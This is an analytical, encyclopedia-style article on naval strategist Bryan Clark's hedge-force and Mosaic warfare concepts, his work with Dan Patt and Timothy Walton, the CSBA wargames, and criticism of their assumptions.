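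The Navy's version is more cautious than Clark's and keeps the main fleet at the center of the strategy. "Tailored offsets," such as autonomous craft that keep an enemy out of an area of sea, are supposed to make that fleet deadlier and harder to destroy. This is close to the supporting role that Clark wants uncrewed craft to outgrow. "Tailored forces" are groups assembled for a particular problem, and they can consist entirely of ordinary warships. Janes expected them to include littoral combat ships, which Clark had wanted to replace with something better armed. Clark would keep hedge forces in the region. The Navy also plans to send ships that are between scheduled deployments, which requires less spending on new equipment, but these ships would take longer to arrive.

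The U.S. Navy is also still buying large ships. In its 2027 budget, it planned for 34 ships and the design of a new battleship, and reaffirmed its commitment to carrier groups. A battleship puts many missiles in one hull. Clark's finding about missile boats suggests that this is risky, though a battleship would have defenses that a cheap uncrewed boat lacks.

Caudle's support is weak evidence that Clark is right. Hudson ran the wargames for the Navy, according to Fabey, and Janes reported that their purpose was to develop hedge forces, so they were a poor test of whether the Navy should adopt such forces. Caudle, the CNO, then cited Clark, and the trade press presented Clark's games as support for Caudle. All of this traces back to the same few people at Hudson. A better test would give a team with no stake in hedge forces the same money to spend on something else and compare the results.

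Other analysts have set out alternatives to the hedge fleet. *Four Fleet Designs*, from the Center for International Maritime Security, compares it with alternatives including the Navy's current plan, which reaches 382 crewed ships in 2056, and a "hybrid fleet" of 350 crewed ships and 150 uncrewed surface vessels. CSIS's *What Can Trump's Budget Buy the Navy?* (2026) treats hedge forces as one of six things the Navy could buy if Congress approves President Trump's proposed $1.5 trillion defense budget. It describes them as a cheap source of combat power, but more munitions would fill magazines sooner, and better maintenance would get more of the present fleet to sea.

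Money may not be the main obstacle. The White House requested $65.8 billion for naval shipbuilding in 2027, and according to *Fy 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment, but Questions Remain* (Reisener, 2026), Navy Secretary John Phelan lost his job largely because the White House was frustrated with slow construction. Clark's plan would help with this because uncrewed boats are easier to build than destroyers, but the Navy has had trouble with them too. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, released a public version of a classified 2025 report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems. According to *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026), the report found that the Navy had to improve how it develops them.

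The war with Iran has added to the strain. In October 2026 Clark discussed the war's effects on the Navy on Defense & Aerospace Report's *CAVASShips Weekly Podcast* (2026), where the hosts asked whether the coming wave of ship repairs could make the service miss its best chance in a generation to grow. Hedge forces might eventually spare crewed ships some deployments, but the Navy won't benefit until it repairs the ships it has already worn out.

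## Work with Dan Patt and Timothy Walton

Clark developed his ideas about uncrewed forces mainly with two colleagues, Dan Patt and Timothy Walton. Patt is an engineer who works on how machines could help officers command a force. Walton specializes in how to supply and protect forces.

### Patt and the origin of Mosaic warfare

According to the Hudson Institute's *Dan Patt*, Patt earned three degrees in aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan and worked in the car and aerospace industries. At DARPA he became deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office, where he managed research on command systems, communications, surveillance and electronic warfare. He also cofounded and ran Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots and software that coordinates them. He joined CSBA as a nonresident fellow and by August 2020 had followed Clark to Hudson, according to the Acquisition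 Talk podcast's *JADC2 and decision-centric warfare with Dan Patt and Bryan Clark* (2020).

Patt also works on strategy for STR, a defense technology company, and supports the automation investments of Thomas H. Lee Partners, a private equity firm. Both firms could gain if the armed forces bought more automation, so he has a commercial interest in a subject he writes about.

According to Hudson's biography, Patt "launched" the Mosaic warfare initiative at DARPA. Magnuson's *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (2018) says that Patt and Thomas Burns, the office's director, coined the term, and credits Burns with getting the Defense Department to talk about it. C4ISRNET's *DARPA's mosaic warfare concept turns complexity into asymmetric advantage* (2017) named both men when DARPA announced the idea in August 2017. These two earlier accounts agree, so Patt and Burns should share the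 credit.

Burns explained the name by comparing existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, which each fit in only one place. Mosaic tiles can go anywhere. Patt told Magnuson that the hard part was getting many small pieces to work toward one goal "without perfect communications and without planning everything in advance."

Clark took up the idea at CSBA. In the 2019 article *Decision Maneuver*, Clark, Patt and Harrison Schramm presented Mosaic warfare as one way to win by making better decisions than the enemy. Schramm is a former Navy helicopter pilot who specializes in the mathematics of military operations. Patt had already used the article's title for a DARPA presentation, which the agency released in January 2018. Much of the thinking therefore came to CSBA from DARPA, which also funded a longer study.

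### Deciding faster than the enemy

In *Mosaic Warfare*, published in February 2020, Clark, Patt and Schramm contrasted their approach with network-centric warfare, which the Navy and others had promoted since the 1990s. Network-centric warfare links sensors and units across a region so that a senior commander can see everything and direct everyone. Clark and his coauthors expected China or Russia to jam those links, so they wanted command to depend on who can still communicate. If a commander loses contact with half the force, an officer who can reach those units takes charge of them. That officer may be junior and have no planning staff, so software has to do much of the staff's work.

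They also paid more attention to the enemy's decisions. The military theorist John Boyd described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Because sensors have become so common, Clark and his colleagues thought it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing. They wanted to attack the next step, orientation, so that an enemy who could see American units still couldn't work out what they were about to do.

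This is easier with many small units than with a few large ones. An attack needs a sensor to find the target, someone to decide whether to fire, and a weapon. Officers call this sequence a kill chain. A destroyer carries all three, so sinking it removes them all at once. Clark and colleagues suggested replacing a group of three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels. If the new group had to destroy a coastal missile battery, one boat could find the battery while another fired at it, or a drone could find it for the frigate. The enemy wouldn't know which vessel mattered most, and if it sank the boat with the sensor, another could take over.

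The study acknowledges that a destroyer has one important advantage, which is that its radar and missiles don't need a radio link to each other. When those parts are split among separate units, they have to communicate by signals that an enemy can jam instead of through cables inside a hull. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* makes the related point that a force of many different pieces puts heavier demands on communications and command. Clark and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having each unit communicate mainly with its neighbors, which pass messages along.

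They did not want to replace the whole force, because small craft can't stay at sea as long as large ships and allies know what the arrival of a carrier group means. They estimated that a tenth of the procurement budget from 2019 to 2035 would come to about $200 billion. In their wargames, they spent only about half of that on the Mosaic force, to allow for support equipment and existing programs that would be hard to cut.

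### How people and machines would share command

Clark and his colleagues called their arrangement "human command and machine control." In the example of the coastal battery, the commander would enter the task, its priority, the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software would list the units within communications range, and the commander would choose which to make available. Each unit would then "bid" for the task by reporting its position, condition and abilities. The software would compare combinations of units, simulate how they might perform and propose one or more plans. The commander would approve one, or change the task and try again. Clark and his colleagues compared the process to a ride-hailing app, which looks for a suitable car near the passenger.

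A person still approves the plan, but that check could weaken over time. The authors expected commanders to examine the software's proposals closely at first and to accept them more readily as it built a good record. Staff officers would initially pass on the orders, but the software could later send them itself. The design stops short of software that chooses its own tasks and approves its own plans.

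The software would also need data about wars that nobody has fought. Clark and colleagues conceded that there would be little data on jamming enemy air-defense radars, and that some might come from simulated radars. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI depends on good data and clear human judgment, and that war may provide too little of either. They conclude that military AI makes people more important. Their argument supports keeping a commander in charge, but it is also a reason to doubt the plans the commander would approve.

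### The three wargames

CSBA tried out the idea in three wargames set around 2035:

- In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attack backed by a great power.
- In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. They had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material.
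- In the third, they attacked a network of radars, missiles and air defenses in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

In each game, a traditional team and a Mosaic team had forces of roughly equal overall strength. The traditional team used the forces the Pentagon expected to have and planned much as a military staff does today. The Mosaic team had a command group and three planning cells. Each cell had a third of the small units and a mock-up of the control software that offered three plans at a time.

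The games were based on the assumption that engineers had solved the main technical problems. The control software and autonomous vehicles worked, and units could exchange data through translation systems such as STITCHES, a DARPA project. Small units were expendable once deployed, and larger ones could mostly rely on their own supplies because the fighting lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles. The third game is hard to fit within that distance because its operations included both Bagamoyo, on the Tanzanian coast, and Madagascar, which are more than 600 nautical miles apart. Perhaps 300 nautical miles was the most that any one unit had to cover.

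Clark and colleagues measured the complexity of each group of units by counting its possible kill chains, the ways it could combine a sensor, a command post and a weapon, and taking the natural logarithm of the total. If all the parts can work together, a group with two sensors, one command post and two weapons has four kill chains and scores 1.4. A group with six sensors, three command posts and six weapons has 108 and scores 4.7. In the third game, three quarters of the Mosaic groups scored higher than three quarters of the traditional ones. This was almost bound to happen, because dividing a force into more pieces multiplies the combinations.

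The Mosaic team also planned faster, with less variation from turn to turn, and carried out more separate actions. Its players said the software gave them "85 percent solutions" that they only had to adjust. But the gap in the number of actions narrowed in the third game, when returning players on the traditional team left more of the tactics to their subordinates. So some of the Mosaic team's advantage came from delegation, which doesn't require AI. The traditional team's delegation didn't last, because mounting losses forced it to plan in detail again. It spent so long on the fifth turn that it had no time to plan the sixth.

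The authors also tracked overmatch, the ratio of American to enemy strength in an engagement. In the third game, the Mosaic team began with many attacks at low overmatch, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and then spread out again. It reached its objectives after two of the three phases. The traditional team also started with attacks in many places, but its losses forced it to take on targets one after another, and it never reached its objectives. The Mosaic team lost more units, but the platforms it lost cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

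### What the games could show

The Mosaic team had both smaller units and planning software, so the games can't separate the effects of the two. Clark and colleagues admitted that the traditional team might have planned faster with a simulation tool of its own. The Mosaic team also had more people. A fairer comparison would include a traditional force with the software and a Mosaic force without it.

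The enemy in the games followed a script, which the organizers could adjust, instead of being played by a person. The games therefore could not show whether complexity confuses an opposing commander. Clark and his coauthors acknowledged this and recommended using a live opponent next time. The Mosaic team won the third game largely by destroying radars and missile launchers. That is good evidence for using many cheap units, at least if they work as assumed, but weak evidence that a force can win by disrupting the enemy's decisions.

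The players' trust in the software is also less reassuring than it sounds. They accepted most of its proposals, but the mock-up gave them little detail to question, and the rules did not let them write their own plans. They tended to choose between plans by a single score, which the authors said was not a true measure of a force's capability. Officers in a hurry might also rely on a single score when using a real system.

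DARPA paid for the study, and Patt had helped start the idea there. Clark and his colleagues thanked two DARPA officials for their guidance. One of them, John Paschkewitz, had recently promoted the concept in an article subtitled "Small and Scalable Are Beautiful" (Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), in *Mosaic Warfare*). Clark and his colleagues disclosed the sponsorship and reported most of the study's weaknesses themselves, so there is no reason to think they hid a bad result. The sponsorship is more likely to have influenced the study's assumptions, since they assumed in the games that the kind of technology DARPA was developing would work.

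### Outside criticism and later articles

Erik Reichborn-Kjennerud of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs reviewed the idea for Norway's Defence Commission in *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring* (2022). He objected that CSBA's games did not allow for China and Russia changing how they fight in response. He also criticized the assumption of a short war with few supply problems, and cautioned readers that DARPA had funded the main reports. The 2020 study partly anticipates these points by calling for more research on logistics and for games in which the enemy has its own Mosaic force.

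Reichborn-Kjennerud's larger concern was nuclear war. American plans since the 1980s have relied on strikes deep inside enemy territory, and a nuclear power whose military systems are collapsing might have to choose between escalation and defeat. Clark and his colleagues did consider escalation on a smaller scale, warning that an enemy might mistake a confusing deployment for the start of an attack and strike first. But they chose scenarios that were unlikely to grow into a large war, so their games provide little evidence about the nuclear danger. That danger matters a great deal here because the concept is meant to make American intentions harder to read.

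Despite these objections, Reichborn-Kjennerud advised Norway to borrow parts of the idea, such as planning around missions instead of individual ships and aircraft. Early evidence from Ukraine suggested that spreading out forces and command had helped against Russia.

Researchers at RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, used a policy game to study whether the Pentagon could buy such a force. Their report, *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, concluded that buying the whole force would probably take too long to keep up with the needs of commanders in the field. In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) used a simpler model, in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and recommended adding more realistic features, such as missiles that run out.

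Another complaint was that the idea was unclear. Takahashi (2020), writing in a Japanese naval staff college journal, found no consistent explanation in the DARPA, CSBA and Mitchell Institute publications of how it differed from earlier theories of military decision-making. Reichborn-Kjennerud also thought CSBA came close to creating a straw man by describing the armed services' own concepts as attrition.

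Clark and Patt were more specific in a January 2021 article, *JADC2 may be built to fight the wrong war*. JADC2, or Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across the armed services. Clark and Patt acknowledged that their own approach still uses attrition but said it depends more on better decisions. They argued that China was more likely to make gains through actions short of war and might never give American forces a reason to fire their long-range missiles, so commanders should prefer plans that keep their options open. Clark and Patt (2021) wanted JADC2 to favor "adaptability over connectivity," and they later criticized its universal standards in *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*.

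Their work on hedge forces kept the small, cheap units but gave them a narrower purpose. In 2020 Clark and colleagues had warned against designing weapons around assumptions about particular conflicts, because those assumptions might be wrong. Building a hedge force for a single conflict makes it easier for the Navy to decide what to buy but gives up some of the flexibility that was Mosaic warfare's main attraction. By 2026 Clark had also turned against most teams of crewed and uncrewed vessels, including, by implication, the frigate and its boats.

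### Walton and the problem of supply

Walton specializes in several of the problems that the Mosaic study left for later. The Hudson Institute's *Timothy A. Walton* lists logistics, long-range missiles, and air and missile defense among his subjects. He studied international politics and security at Georgetown University and Chinese at Nanjing University. According to CSBA's *Timothy A. Walton*, he consulted at Delex Systems, where he helped Navy offices plan for uncrewed, electromagnetic and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. He also led Army studies of air defense and field artillery, and advised defense companies at Alios Consulting Group. At CSBA he contributed to the 2017 fleet study before moving to Hudson.

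The Mosaic study warned that scattered units would need new kinds of supply chains, citing a 2019 report on maritime logistics by Walton, Ryan Boone and Schramm. Clark and Walton applied decision-centric warfare to the surface fleet in *Taking Back the Seas*, which CSBA published at the end of 2019. They proposed replacing the large uncrewed vessels the Navy was planning with corvettes, small warships that would normally carry a few sailors but could sail without them. Sailors can make repairs, and their presence makes it much harder for an opponent to tow the vessel away, a risk Clark had raised in 2017. Clark and Walton wrote their 2020 fleet plan, *American Sea Power at a Crossroads*, with Seth Cropsey, a former deputy undersecretary of the Navy.

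In *Resilient Aerial Refueling* (2021), Clark and Walton examined the tanker aircraft that let fighters and bombers fly long distances. Tankers need long runways and a lot of fuel, and many of the places in the western Pacific that have both are within range of Chinese missiles. The two wanted the Air Force to spread its tankers across more airfields and make its fuel supply harder to disrupt. Buying new tankers would not be enough if they had nowhere safe to refill.

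Clark usually starts from what new technology might allow a commander to do when he writes with Patt, and from what ships and aircraft need to keep fighting when he writes with Walton. The second approach is a useful check on the first, since software can reassign a boat in seconds but the boat still needs fuel to get there. Clark's other regular coauthors have included Mark Gunzinger and Jesse Sloman at CSBA and Nadia Schadlow at Hudson.
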